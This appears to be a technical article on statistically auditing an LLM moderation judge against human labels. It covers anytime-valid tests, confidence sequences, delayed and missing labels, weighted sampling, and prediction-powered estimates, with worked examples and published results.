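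The null hypothesis in the alarm test covers every agreement rate from 90% to 100%. Hendriksen and colleagues show that with such a null, the Bayes factor controls false alarms only on average over the prior for those rates. The false-alarm risk for a judge at exactly 90% can be much higher than that average.

Suppose the auditor starts by treating all agreement rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and raises an alarm when the posterior probability of a rate below 90% exceeds 95%. Seven disagreements in the first 40 labels are enough to raise the alarm. A judge at exactly 90% has a 10% chance of at least that many on the first day. If the auditor keeps checking, a false alarm is eventually certain, for the same reason as with an ordinary confidence interval. With λ = 1.11, the alarm wealth after the same 40 labels is only 2.6.

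A Bayesian could fairly object that the uniform prior is too vague for a judge that agreed with people on 450 of 500 items at launch. Adding those 500 results to the prior lowers the posterior probability that the agreement rate is below 90% from 95% to about 69%, well below the alarm threshold. But if the launch data no longer describe current traffic, the updated prior will delay a correct alarm. It also doesn't remove the long-run problem when the true rate is exactly 90%, because enough new labels will outweigh any fixed prior that spreads its probability smoothly around that rate.

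An auditor can avoid this problem by representing the healthy hypothesis by a rate of exactly 90% and using the prior only to weight the lower rates. The Bayes factor is then a mixture of valid bets, so it controls false alarms whenever the true rate is 90% or more, even if the prior is poor. The auditor can use this factor to decide when to raise an alarm, and combine it with the best available prior to estimate the probability that the judge has failed.

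## Confidence sequences: an interval for agreement that holds at every look

A wealth test shows whether the agreement rate lies on one side of a chosen level, but an auditor often wants to know how high the rate is. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every label, and with a stated probability all these intervals contain the true rate. The auditor can use them to clear the judge, raise an alarm or estimate agreement to within a few points.

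Let *C*ₙ be the interval after *n* labels. An ordinary 95% confidence interval satisfies

for every *n*: P(*p* is in *C*ₙ) ≥ 95%,

while a confidence sequence satisfies

P(for every *n*: *p* is in *C*ₙ) ≥ 95%.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, say the key difference between ordinary confidence intervals and confidence sequences is where "for every *n*" appears in the coverage guarantee. Suppose 1,000 auditors each monitor a judge with a constant agreement rate. With ordinary 95% intervals, about 50 auditors have an interval that misses the true rate at any given number of labels, but not always the same 50, so the number who have been wrong at least once keeps growing. With 95% confidence sequences, on average no more than 50 are ever wrong.

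Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, prove that the guarantee also holds at a time chosen in hindsight. An auditor can look back over a year of intervals and report the most alarming one, and it still has at most a 5% chance of missing the true rate.

### Testing every candidate rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas construct a confidence sequence by betting against every possible agreement rate at once. For each candidate rate *m* between 0 and 1, the auditor starts a separate game with one unit of wealth and bets on the same labels. The interval contains every *m* for which the wealth is still below 1/α, which is 20 for a 95% confidence sequence.

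The auditor runs infinitely many tests, one for each candidate agreement rate, but doesn't need to correct for their number. The only possible error is excluding the true rate, and only the game that tests the true rate can do that. By Ville's inequality, the wealth in that game has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

For yes-or-no labels, the auditor can do this with the binomial distribution alone. In the game against *m*, the auditor divides the initial unit evenly among all alternative rates from 0 to 1 and bets each part as a likelihood ratio against *m*. After *A* agreements in *n* labels, the total wealth is

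1 / [(*n* + 1) × P(exactly *A* agreements in *n* labels, if the rate is *m*)].

The interval therefore contains every *m* for which this binomial probability exceeds α/(*n* + 1). Howard and colleagues trace this kind of mixture to Ville's 1939 work.

Suppose 36 of the first day's 40 labels are agreements. The cut-off is 0.05/41, or 0.12%. If the true agreement rate is 80%, the probability of exactly 36 agreements is 4.7%, so 80% stays in the interval. At 65%, the probability is 0.025%, which corresponds to a wealth of 97, so the auditor excludes 65%. The full interval runs from about 69% to 99%.

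### A closed formula

Other ways of betting produce a formula that needs no search over candidates. *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) notes that the classical Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting. Hoeffding's inequality implies that, for any label *X* between 0 and 1 with mean *m* and any number λ, the factor

exp(λ(*X* − *m*) − λ²/8)

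has an expected value of at most one. Its product over the labels is therefore a valid wealth. The auditor can average this wealth over a normal distribution of λ with mean zero and standard deviation 2ρ, where ρ is a constant chosen in advance. If *S* = *A* − *nm* is the difference between the observed and expected number of agreements, the average is

exp(2ρ²*S*²/(*n*ρ² + 1)) / √(*n*ρ² + 1).

Keeping the candidates for which this is below 1/α gives the normal-mixture interval

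*p̂* ± ½ √{ [2(*n*ρ² + 1)/(*n*²ρ²)] × ln(√(*n*ρ² + 1)/α) }.

The factor ½ is the largest standard deviation that a label between 0 and 1 can have. The constant ρ determines the number of labels at which the interval is tightest compared with a single-look interval. With ρ = 0.126 and α = 5%, that number is about 500.

| Labels | Normal mixture, valid at every look | Hoeffding, valid at one planned look |
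|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 0.168 | ± 0.136 |
| 500 | ± 0.068 | ± 0.061 |
| 2,000 | ± 0.035 | ± 0.030 |

Protection against repeated looks widens the interval by 12% at 500 labels and by 24% at 100. The auditor does not need to guess the audit's length precisely. Howard and colleagues calculate that the half-width is about 3.0 worst-case standard errors at the sample size the interval is tuned for and 3.6 at a hundred times that size. Because this multiple grows so slowly, they advise tuning for a sample size at the low end of the plausible range.

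### Why other versions are narrower near 90% agreement

A label has a standard deviation of ½ only when agreement is 50%. At 90% it is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, so the formula above allows for much more variation than the labels have. Empirical-Bernstein intervals instead estimate the variation from the data. Before each label, the auditor predicts its value, for example with the average of the earlier labels. The sum of squared prediction errors then replaces the worst-case variance, and extra terms in the bound account for the uncertainty of this estimate.

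Betting intervals also account for how variation depends on the candidate rate. Ten disagreements in 100 labels would be very surprising if agreement were 97%, since we would expect three. They would be less surprising if agreement were 83%, since we would expect 17, with a standard deviation of nearly four. The betting interval therefore extends less far above 90% than below it.

The next table compares 95% intervals when the judge agrees with exactly 90% of the human labels. The betting interval is the binomial version above. The empirical-Bernstein interval averages over bets from 0 to 1 and assumes a mean squared prediction error of 0.09.

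| Interval | 100 labels | 500 labels | 2,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook, one planned look | 84.1–95.9% | 87.4–92.6% | 88.7–91.3% |
| Hoeffding, one planned look | 76.4–100% | 83.9–96.1% | 87.0–93.0% |
| Normal mixture, every look | 73.2–100% | 83.2–96.8% | 86.5–93.5% |
| Empirical Bernstein, every look | 77–100% | 85.0–95.0% | 87.6–92.4% |
| Betting, every look | 77.2–97.1% | 84.5–94.1% | 87.3–92.3% |

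At 500 labels, the betting and empirical-Bernstein intervals are narrower than even the single-look Hoeffding interval. They are still almost twice as wide as the textbook interval, and this second comparison is a fairer measure of how much continuous checking widens the interval.

*Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021) replaces the ½ in the normal-mixture formula with the standard deviation of the labels seen so far. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the half-width at 500 labels falls from 6.8 to 4.1 points. However, the guarantee is only approximate and holds for large samples. A judge with 90% agreement has a 35% chance of agreeing on all of the first ten labels. If it does, the estimated standard deviation is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 100%. A similar shortcut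 exceeded its permitted error rate when Howard and colleagues tested it on simulated data with a rate of 1%. The betting or empirical-Bernstein version is therefore a better choice for auditing a judge that rarely disagrees with people.

Mathis and Waudby-Smith narrow the approximate interval a little further by limiting the guarantee to a range of sample sizes chosen by the auditor. For a range of 200 to 2,000 labels, the half-width at 500 labels falls from about 4.1 to 3.8 points, so allowing an unlimited number of labels adds little to the width in this case.

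### A constant rate or an average of changing rates

The betting interval is an interval for a single rate that stays constant. If the rate changes, the auditor can instead estimate the average rate so far,

*p̄*ₙ = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n*,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of agreement on label *i*, given the earlier labels. Howard and colleagues prove that their empirical-Bernstein intervals contain this moving average at every *n* with the stated probability. They call one way of computing the intervals a conjugate mixture, because it averages over bets with a distribution that makes the calculation manageable.

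Suppose the judge agrees with people on 95% of the first 500 labels and 75% of the next 500. The betting interval runs from 90.6% to 97.8% after 500 labels and from 80.6% to 88.8% after 1,000. An auditor who assumes a constant rate can normally narrow the interval by keeping only the values that belong to every interval so far, but these two intervals don't overlap, so no values would remain. Howard and colleagues regard drift as the likely explanation when this happens, and they recommend against intersecting the intervals if the rate may change.

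After 1,000 labels, the empirical-Bernstein interval runs from about 81% to 89%. It contains the average agreement rate of 85% but not the current rate of 75%, because it is designed to cover only the average. The longer the record, the more slowly that average responds to a recent decline.

The monitoring tool GLIDE applies an empirical-Bernstein bound to the average result of each batch of labels. The bound is valid but can be very slow with small batches, because the formula counts each batch as one observation between 0 and 1, however many labels it contains. Suppose disagreement is 20% from the start and the team wants an alarm when the lower bound exceeds 10%. With one batch of 40 labels a day, the formula in GLIDE's documentation takes about seven weeks to raise the alarm. If each label is its own batch, it takes about 190 labels, or five days.

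### Comparing current disagreement with launch

To test whether the judge has become worse since launch, Podkopaev and Ramdas combine two bounds on the disagreement rate:

1. From the launch labels, compute an upper bound *U* that is below the true launch rate with probability at most δ₁.
2. After each new label, compute a lower bound *L*ₙ on current disagreement. The probability that it ever exceeds the true rate is at most δ₂.
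3. Raise an alarm when *L*ₙ > *U* + ε, where ε is the increase that the team tolerates.

If both bounds are correct and disagreement has risen by no more than ε, *L*ₙ cannot exceed *U* + ε. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which happens with probability at most δ₁ + δ₂. The launch bound can be an ordinary one because the auditor computes it once, but the current bound must hold at every look. To test for a relative increase, such as 10% more disagreement than at launch, the auditor compares *L*ₙ with (1 + ε)*U* instead.

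In the running example, the judge disagreed with people on 50 of 500 launch items. With a total error probability of 5%, split equally between the launch and current bounds, the upper bound on launch disagreement is about 13%. If the team tolerates an increase of five points, the lower bound on current disagreement must exceed 18% to show a larger increase. The next table shows roughly how many labels this takes if disagreement has risen to 20%, using the best constant bet and ignoring overshoot.

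| Launch labels | Upper bound at launch | Tolerance | Alarm line | Labels until an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.0% | 5 points | 18.0% | 2,700 |
| 500 | 13.0% | None | 13.0% | 190 |
| 5,000 | 10.9% | 5 points | 15.9% | 620 |
| 5,000 | 10.9% | None | 10.9% | 100 |

With a tolerance of five points and 500 launch labels, the alarm for a failing judge takes more than two months. Uncertainty about agreement at launch adds three points to the tolerance, which leaves a gap of only two points to detect. A larger launch sample helps, but 4,500 extra labels are as many as 112 days of auditing would use. Testing against the fixed healthy level of 90% is much more practical for this judge, because it takes only about 67 labels when agreement is 80%.

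Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on simulated data and images. In one simulation, a classifier that had to separate two overlapping groups became less accurate when their shares changed. The method used 1,000 launch items, allowed a five-point increase in errors and received up to 2,000 new items in batches of 50. Over 250 repetitions, the betting bounds detected harmful changes most often and with the fewest labels, while Hoeffding bounds did worst.

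In another simulation, the share of one group rose from 25% to 85%, increasing by ten percentage points after every 200 items. Of the bounds compared, only the conjugate-mixture empirical-Bernstein bound was valid for the resulting average error, and it consistently led to an alarm. Using it sacrifices little tightness, since the betting bound was tighter only for small samples in a comparison where the error rate was constant.

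For the image tests, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits and then gave it digits that were blurred, shifted sideways, or had a zigzag drawn over them. With a tolerance of ten points, only the sideways shift consistently triggered an alarm, although it looks harmless to people. Training five networks gave the same result for the shifted digits. On colour photographs, the team monitored a model that outputs a set of possible labels, and counted an error when the set didn't include the correct one. With a tolerance of five points, only the heaviest of three levels of artificial fog consistently triggered an alarm.

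They also examined conformal test martingales, which test for any departure from identically distributed data. These tests did not detect a harmful shift that was present from the first item, because the data did not change after that. The tests also responded similarly to slow drifts that were harmful and ones that were harmless. An auditor who cares about wrong verdicts should therefore test the agreement rate directly instead of trying to detect any change in the data.

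None of these experiments involved a model judge or disagreement among human labellers. In the image tests, the distortion was present from the first new item, so there was no long run of good results beforehand to delay the alarm.

### Using the interval and misreading it

In the running example, the auditor clears the judge when the whole interval lies above 80% and raises an alarm when the whole interval lies below 90%. With 36 agreements a day, the auditor can clear the judge after four days using the betting interval, or after six using the normal-mixture interval. The clearance bet from the previous section needs only 81 labels, or just over two days, because it tests one level against one alternative. A dedicated test like this is the better choice for an auditor who needs only a yes-or-no decision.

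The interval is more flexible than a test of a single rate because it assesses every candidate rate at once. If a manager asks in the third month whether agreement exceeds 82%, the auditor can answer from the existing interval without a new test or error budget. The answer is valid even if the results prompted the question. It does not show whether 82% is good enough, which depends on the harm from wrong verdicts.

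An interval that contains 90% does not show that the judge is healthy, since it may also contain 80%, as the first day's does. An interval for the average rate can also mislead someone who reads it as an interval for today's rate, because a decision that is correct for the average can be wrong for current traffic. In the example where agreement fell from 95% to 75%, the interval from 81% to 89% lies above the failing level and would support a clearance, although the judge is now failing. If agreement had instead risen from 75% to 95%, the interval would be about the same. It lies below the healthy level, so it would support an alarm about a judge that has already recovered.

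The auditor can also stop when the interval is narrow enough, for example when it extends no more than three percentage points to either side. The guarantee still holds even though this stopping rule depends on the data. At 90% agreement, the empirical-Bernstein interval reaches this precision after about 1,330 labels, or 33 days, and the normal-mixture interval after about 2,800, or 70 days. An interval from 76% to 82% would also meet the target, but it would neither support a clearance nor rule out that the judge is failing.

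The observed share also tends to overstate the true rate when the auditor stops at a clearance, because the interval often rises above 80% just after a lucky run of agreements. The auditor should therefore report the whole interval and the dates of the labels behind it.

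## Choosing which verdicts humans label, and handling late labels

The tests and intervals described so far require that the verdicts sent to human reviewers be a random sample of current traffic, and that when a label enters the calculation not depend on whether it agrees with the judge. A team breaks the first condition if it labels whatever users complain about, and it can break the second without noticing if it sends disputed cases to a second reviewer.

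### Random selection at a known audit probability

The simplest design gives every verdict the same audit probability, which is 0.4% in the running example. The auditor can wait until the end of the day and draw 40 of the 10,000 verdicts. Alternatively, a program can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each verdict and send the item to a reviewer if the number is below 0.004. The second method doesn't require the day's total in advance, but the number of labels varies, usually between about 28 and 52 a day. Either way, the draw should come after the verdict, so that nobody who runs the judge can treat audited items differently. The auditor should store the audit probability with each label.

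User complaints cannot replace this draw. Suppose that the judge reviews 10,000 posts a day. It wrongly removes 600, rightly removes 400 and misses 100 that a human would remove, so it agrees with people on 93% of its verdicts. If half of the users with wrongly removed posts appeal, and a tenth of those with rightly removed ones, the platform receives 340 appeals, and the judge is right in 12% of them. If the platform then adds a one-click appeal that everyone uses, it receives 1,000 appeals, and the judge is right in 40% of them, although the judge has not changed. Neither set of appeals includes the 100 missed violations, and a judge that removed nothing would cause no appeals, however many violations it missed.

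Letting reviewers pick their own cases causes a similar problem. A reviewer who looks for doubtful verdicts will find more disagreements than a random draw would, while one who is short of time may pick easy posts. If the judge agrees with people on only 70% of the posts reviewers pick, the alarm wealth will reach 20 after about 24 labels, even if the judge agrees with people on 90% of all traffic.

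The auditor cannot correct a sample drawn from complaints afterwards, because nobody knows how likely each verdict was to enter it. Complaints can still help the auditor decide which group of posts to test next with fresh random labels. The auditor can also give verdicts with complaints a higher audit probability, as long as that probability is known and the analysis accounts for it.

### Labels that come back late

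Suppose agreements come back within an hour, but each disagreement goes to an expert for adjudication, which takes three days. The first labels back are all agreements. In the clearance test, each agreement multiplies the wealth by 1.125, so 26 agreements in a row bring it to 21 and clear the judge. A judge whose true agreement rate is 80% gets at least 26 agreements among a day's 40 labels on 99% of days. An auditor who counts labels as they arrive would therefore clear almost every such judge on the first day, even though the test is meant to limit the risk of clearing a failing judge to 5%.

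Delays in the labels that agree with the judge cause false alarms. If reviewers deal with disagreements first, five disagreements are enough to raise an alarm, and a healthy judge produces at least five on 37% of days.

Data are "missing not at random" when the chance of seeing a value depends on the value itself. More sophisticated estimates do not solve this problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) notes that prediction-powered inference, which supplements human labels with a model's predictions, is known to fail in this situation.

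One remedy is to process the labels in the order the auditor drew the items. If the fifth item is still with the expert, all later items wait, even if their labels are already back. With 80% agreement, an average of four labels come before the first disagreement, so the auditor can use very few on the first day. After that, the audit runs about three days behind. The wealth passes through the same values as it would without delays, so the error guarantee is unchanged.

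With this remedy, if bets depend on past labels, the bet on each item must ignore how long that item's label has been pending. An auditor who knows that the fifth item has gone to adjudication also knows that its label is a disagreement, and could otherwise bet accordingly. A constant bet avoids this problem.

Closing whole batches is easier to organise. The auditor treats each day's 40 items as one batch and updates the wealth only when all 40 labels are final. Even at 90% agreement, only 1.5% of batches have no disagreements, so nearly every batch closes three days late.

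### Labels that never come back

Some labels never arrive, for example because a user deleted the post or a reviewer skipped it. The plan should set a deadline, such as seven days, after which the auditor counts a missing label as a disagreement in the clearance test and as an agreement in the alarm test. Leaving these items out is risky because reviewers may skip the posts that are hardest to judge.

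This keeps both guarantees because the calculated wealth is never higher than the wealth with the true labels. In the clearance test, a disagreement lowers the wealth and an agreement raises it, so assuming a disagreement cannot overstate the wealth. If the calculated wealth reaches 20, the true wealth has reached it too. The same argument applies to the alarm test, with agreement and disagreement swapped. If a missing label arrives after the deadline, the auditor can replace the assumed label with it.

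Clearing a judge with this method can require many human labels. The table is based on the constant bets from earlier sections and the assumption that labels showing agreement and disagreement are equally likely to go missing.

| Labels missing at the deadline | Items drawn to clear a judge at 90% | Items drawn to raise an alarm at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 67 |
| 2% | 136 | 73 |
| 5% | Wealth hardly grows | 83 |

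One disagreement cancels about six agreements in the clearance test, so counting even a few missing labels as disagreements greatly weakens the evidence for clearing the judge. If 5% of labels are missing, the test still clears the judge with a smaller bet, but only after about 290 items. It is usually better to prevent missing labels. The platform can save a copy of each post when the judge gives its verdict, and a second reviewer can label whatever the first one skipped.

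With a constant bet, the auditor can also apply these assumptions before the deadline to items whose labels haven't arrived. This often removes the delay for clearance. If 36 agreements are back and the expert still has four items, counting the four as disagreements gives a clearance wealth of 4.3, the same as the final labels will give if the expert confirms all four disagreements. For an alarm, the four count as agreements until their labels arrive, so the alarm still has to wait for the expert.

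### Weighting labels when audit probabilities differ

If every verdict is equally likely to be audited, most labels go to verdicts that are almost certainly right, so an auditor may prefer to concentrate on doubtful ones. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* similarly recommends that studies of a fixed size collect more human ratings for the types of item on which a model predicts human ratings poorly.

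Suppose a second model reads every post and verdict and flags 1,000 of the day's 10,000 verdicts as doubtful. The judge and the human would disagree on 55% of the flagged verdicts and on 5% of the other 9,000. That makes 550 + 450 = 1,000 disagreements, so the agreement rate is 90%.

The auditor draws 20 flagged and 20 unflagged verdicts. On average, people disagree with 11 of the flagged verdicts and 1 of the unflagged ones. The raw disagreement rate is therefore 12 in 40, or 30%, which is three times the true rate. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each label by the probability that its verdict was audited. That probability was 20 in 1,000 for a flagged verdict and 20 in 9,000 for an unflagged one, so each flagged label represents 50 verdicts and each unflagged label represents 450. The weighted number of disagreements is 11 × 50 + 1 × 450 = 1,000, which equals the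 true number.

The correction works even if the second model flags the wrong verdicts, because the weights depend only on audit probabilities that the auditor has set. But every verdict needs some chance of selection. If the auditor never labelled unflagged verdicts, no weight could recover the 450 disagreements among them.

### Correcting the estimate with predictions

The second model can also improve the estimate itself. Prediction-powered inference starts from the model's average prediction for all the traffic and uses the human labels to measure how far off it is. Let *D* be 1 if the human disagrees with a verdict and 0 otherwise, and let *m* be the predicted probability of disagreement, here 0.55 for a flagged verdict and 0.05 for any other. The score for a labelled verdict is

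*Z* = *m̄* + (*D* − *m*)/*r*,

where *m̄* is the average prediction for all 10,000 verdicts and *r* is the verdict's chance of selection relative to an equal draw. With equal audit probabilities, *r* is 1. Here *m̄* is 0.10, so a flagged verdict scores 0.55 for a disagreement and −0.45 for an agreement. The scores for an unflagged verdict are 1.05 and 0.05.

The average score equals the true disagreement rate, however poor the predictions are. A verdict twice as likely to be sampled has its prediction error divided by two, so the selection cancels out. The average of (*D* − *m*)/*r* is therefore the true disagreement rate minus *m̄*, and adding *m̄* gives the true rate. If the second model predicts far too much disagreement, *m̄* is too high, but the average of (*D* − *m*)/*r* is lower by the same amount. This requires only that the auditor fix the predictions and audit probabilities before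 seeing the label.

The score can therefore replace the label in a wealth test. The clearance factor becomes 1 + λ(0.20 − *Z*), and the alarm factor becomes 1 + λ(*Z* − 0.10). For a judge at exactly the failing level, the average of *Z* is 0.20 and the expected clearance factor is 1, so the risk of a false clearance is still at most 5%. The bet must also be small enough that no possible score can make the wealth negative.

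*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (2025) makes the correction more general by applying it to the wealth factor instead of the label. If *e*(*D*) is the factor for a label, ξ is 1 for a verdict that goes to a human and 0 for any other, and π is the audit probability, each verdict contributes the factor

*e*(*m*) + (ξ/π) × (*e*(*D*) − *e*(*m*)).

The paper proves that if the original wealth is a supermartingale, the corrected wealth is one too. For the linear factors used here, correcting the factor and correcting the label give the same result.

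The next table compares four designs for the moderation judge at 90% agreement. The standard error is for one day's estimate from 40 labels. The last column assumes the best constant bet and ignores overshoot.

| Draw | Predictions in the estimate | Standard error | Labels until clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | No | 4.7 points | 82 |
| Equal probabilities | Yes | 4.1 points | 64 |
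| One label in five from flagged verdicts | Yes | 3.9 points | 67 |
| Half the labels from flagged verdicts | Yes | 4.5 points | 105 |

Using the predictions in the estimate provides most of the benefit, even with an equal draw. Taking one label in five from flagged verdicts gives nearly the smallest possible standard error, but clearance takes slightly longer than with an equal draw. When half the labels come from flagged verdicts, clearance takes longer than it does without predictions. Unflagged verdicts are then so underrepresented in the sample that a single disagreement among them scores 1.81, and the auditor has to keep every bet small in case one turns up.

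Poor predictions slow the audit but do not affect its validity. If the second model flagged verdicts at random and still predicted 55% and 5%, clearance with an equal draw would take 91 labels instead of 82. The auditor can reduce this delay by multiplying the predictions by a factor estimated from past labels, which will be close to zero if the predictions are useless.

The correction helps less with the alarm. Suppose agreement falls to 80% and the second model flags 2,000 verdicts, 55% of which are disagreements. The alarm then needs about 67 labels to go off, with or without the predictions. Each unexpected disagreement adds a lot of evidence in the plain alarm test, and the correction makes many of those disagreements less unexpected.

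### Three methods from 2026

Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM), from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, adds predictions to Podkopaev and Ramdas's comparison of the current error rate with the rate at launch. At each step, PPRM takes a few labelled items and a larger number of unlabelled ones. It estimates the error rate as

(true errors on labelled items) + η × (predicted errors on unlabelled items − predicted errors on labelled items),

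where each term is an average and η determines how much the estimate relies on the predictions. PPRM chooses η from the previous 60 steps. Labelled and unlabelled items come from the same traffic, so the two predicted averages are equal in expectation and the estimate is unbiased.

In the main experiment with language models, PPRM monitored a small question-answering model with one labelled and 15 unlabelled items per step. From step 200, the stream contained harder questions that the model could not answer correctly. The average error rate since the start passed the permitted limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, and the method using labels alone raised one at about step 530. The predictions therefore shortened the delay after step 280 from about 250 steps to 220, or 12%. The total error budget was 25%, five times that in the running example, so a stricter audit would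 take longer to raise an alarm.

The gain depended on which model made the predictions. The table gives the average step of the alarm.

| Model that made the predictions | η fixed at 1 | η chosen from past data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

With the weakest model and a fixed η, the predictions barely reduced the delay. With the strongest model, they cut the delay after step 280 by about a third. In a separate run without a harmful change, the false alarm rate stayed below its target throughout.

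The second method measures exactly what an auditor of a model judge wants to know. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, estimated how often a judge built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the same chatbot answer as people did in 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two answers. Three cheaper models also judged every comparison. The method, called AAELI, works as follows:

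1. Audit every item with the same probability until at least 30 labels are in.
2. From the labels so far, learn to predict the next label and its standard deviation, using the cheaper models' outputs.
3. Set each item's audit probability in proportion to this predicted standard deviation, but never below a fixed minimum.
4. Weight and correct each label, and compute a betting interval from the results.

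The true agreement rate was about 62%. AAELI needed about 870 labels on average for an interval 0.10 wide, or roughly five points on either side. This was about 21% fewer than the best competing method, which mixes uncertainty-based and equal sampling and needed about 1,100. It was also about 27% fewer than the roughly 1,200 labels that equal sampling without predictions would need, according to the binomial betting formula from the previous section.

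Gao and colleagues used simulated data to separate the effect of choosing which items to audit from the effect of the estimate. With everything else equal, their learned audit probabilities reduced the number of labels needed by 10.4% compared with equal probabilities. Auditing the items on which the cheaper models were unsure worked about as well as equal sampling, and auditing those on which these models disagreed was markedly worse. The best audit probability depends on how uncertain the human label is, which disagreement among models predicts poorly. Changes to the estimate and the betting produced a larger reduction of 36.4% compared with an existing prediction-powered method under equal sampling.

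The intervals kept their 95% coverage when Gao and colleagues gave the cheaper models a strong common bias, made their errors highly correlated, or reversed part of their signal on 8% of the items. This supports the argument that validity depends on the random draw. But the method assumes that the traffic stays the same and that human labels contain no errors. Gao and colleagues also audited 20% of the items, 50 times the share in the moderation example.

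The third method, SOLD (Sequential Decisions with Optimal Labelling Designs), is used to decide whether to keep an update to a model. For each prompt in a fixed pool, the outcome is 1 if only the new version answers correctly, −1 if only the old version does, and 0 otherwise. The average outcome θ is the change in accuracy. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the update is an improvement if θ is above 0.05, a deterioration if it is below −0.05, and negligible in between. A team could use the same three-way decision to choose between two versions of a moderation judge, with human verdicts as the correct answers.

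SOLD runs four one-sided tests on the same labels. One tests whether θ is above 0.05 and another whether it is below −0.05, and either conclusion needs only one rejection. To call the change negligible, SOLD needs both of the other tests to reject, showing that θ is below 0.05 and above −0.05. For any true θ, a wrong decision requires an error in one of only two tests, so each test gets half of the total allowed error probability. With a total of 5%, a test rejects when its wealth reaches 40.

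SOLD's most useful finding is that rarely labelling items on which the predicting model is confident can force the test to make smaller bets. Neyman allocation, the usual way to minimise the variance of an estimate, selects each item in proportion to the predicted standard deviation of its outcome. If the model gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right on a prompt, Neyman allocation labels that prompt about a sixth as often as one where the model considers either version equally likely to be the only correct one. If the confident prediction is wrong, though, the outcome can be −1 when the prediction was close to 1, and dividing this error by the small selection probability gives an extremely low score. The test must keep its bets small enough to survive that score even if it never occurs. Zhou and colleagues calculate that the confident prompt restricts the bet about 11 times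 as much as the other one.

SOLD therefore sets a minimum on how often it labels each prompt. This minimum is proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the prediction, so a confident prediction of improvement gets a high minimum. SOLD distributes labels beyond the minimum to make the wealth grow as fast as possible.

Simulations confirmed the problem with Neyman allocation. The hardest case was a pool of 3,000 prompts with a true gain of seven points and a tolerance of five. Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels when the predicting model was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when it was 99.9% accurate. The more accurate model made confident predictions on more prompts, so Neyman allocation undersampled more of them. SOLD needed 518 labels with the 99.9% accurate model.

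Equal sampling needed far fewer labels than Neyman allocation. Across 40 simulated settings, equal sampling with predictions in the estimate needed 1.16 times as many labels as SOLD on average, equal sampling without predictions needed 2.45 times as many, and Neyman allocation needed 6.49 times as many. On updates tested with MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, the three figures were 1.36, 5.41 and 9.47. Using predictions produced the large saving, and SOLD's more elaborate selection added a smaller one.

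### How much predictions and selection can save

The reduction in labels depends on the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance of the best prediction-powered estimate. It implies that predictions save a share

ρ² / (1 + *n*/*N*)

of the human labels, where ρ is the correlation, *n* is the number of human labels and *N* is the number of additional items with predictions only. In the moderation example ρ is 0.5, so the saving for an estimate of given precision is about 25%. The second model does not have to read all the traffic. With 40 labels a day and predictions for another 1,000 verdicts, the saving is still 24%.

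A second model can predict accurately without reducing the number of human labels needed. For example, a model that always predicts agreement is right 90% of the time if the judge is healthy, but its predictions never vary, so they are uncorrelated with actual disagreement.

By the paper's main theorem, no unbiased method of this kind can save more than half of the labels if the predicting model is no more accurate than the model under evaluation. An audit can therefore save more than half only if the second model matches human verdicts better than the deployed judge does. Suppose that both models agree with people 90% of the time, and that the second model predicts a disagreement whenever its own verdict differs from the judge's. If their errors are independent, the saving is 39%. If half of each model's errors are shared with the other, the saving falls to 20%, because the two verdicts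 match on the shared errors and no disagreement is predicted. Shared errors are likely, since different language models often fail on the same items.

A second model that agreed with people 97% of the time and made independent errors would save about 73% of the human labels. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings of more than half only when the best models of the time evaluated much weaker ones. A moderation platform can have such a gap if it uses a small, cheap judge for all its traffic and can afford a strong model for a tenth of it. Disagreement among reviewers limits these predictions too.

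*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for another correction method. That method's bias-corrected estimates have lower variance than estimates from human labels alone only for certain combinations of the judge's error rates and the quantity being measured.

The evidence for choosing items adaptively is weaker than the evidence for using predictions. In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) reran Zrnic and Candès's experiment on post-election survey data. Zrnic and Candès's method gives equal weight to uncertainty-based and uniform sampling, but purely uniform sampling produced slightly narrower intervals. The pattern was similar on real datasets of politeness scores and wine ratings, and on a synthetic dataset.

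Sfyraki and Wang also proved that if a rule learns well from earlier items but sets the audit probability without using the current one, it converges to the highest constant probability that the budget allows. Past uncertainty alone is therefore no reason to vary the audit probability. The theorem does not cover rules that use the current item, as AAELI and SOLD do. In the experiments, however, the uncertainty-based rule, which does use the current item, was no better than a nearly constant probability.

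These results are compatible with the 10.4% saving from AAELI's audit rule. How much selection can help depends on how much the uncertainty of human labels varies between items, and Gao and colleagues simulated a population in which one group of items was much less predictable than the rest. An auditor whose traffic has no such group should expect a smaller gain.

### When plain random sampling is enough

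Drawing verdicts with equal probability, without using a second model's predictions, is enough when the main goal is to catch a collapse in agreement. In the moderation example, even a useful second model does not speed up that alarm. An equal draw is also the better choice when the second model is no stronger than the judge and probably shares its errors, or when the team cannot reliably record audit probabilities. The same labels can then be used without weights to answer other questions, such as how the judge performs on posts that humans would remove.

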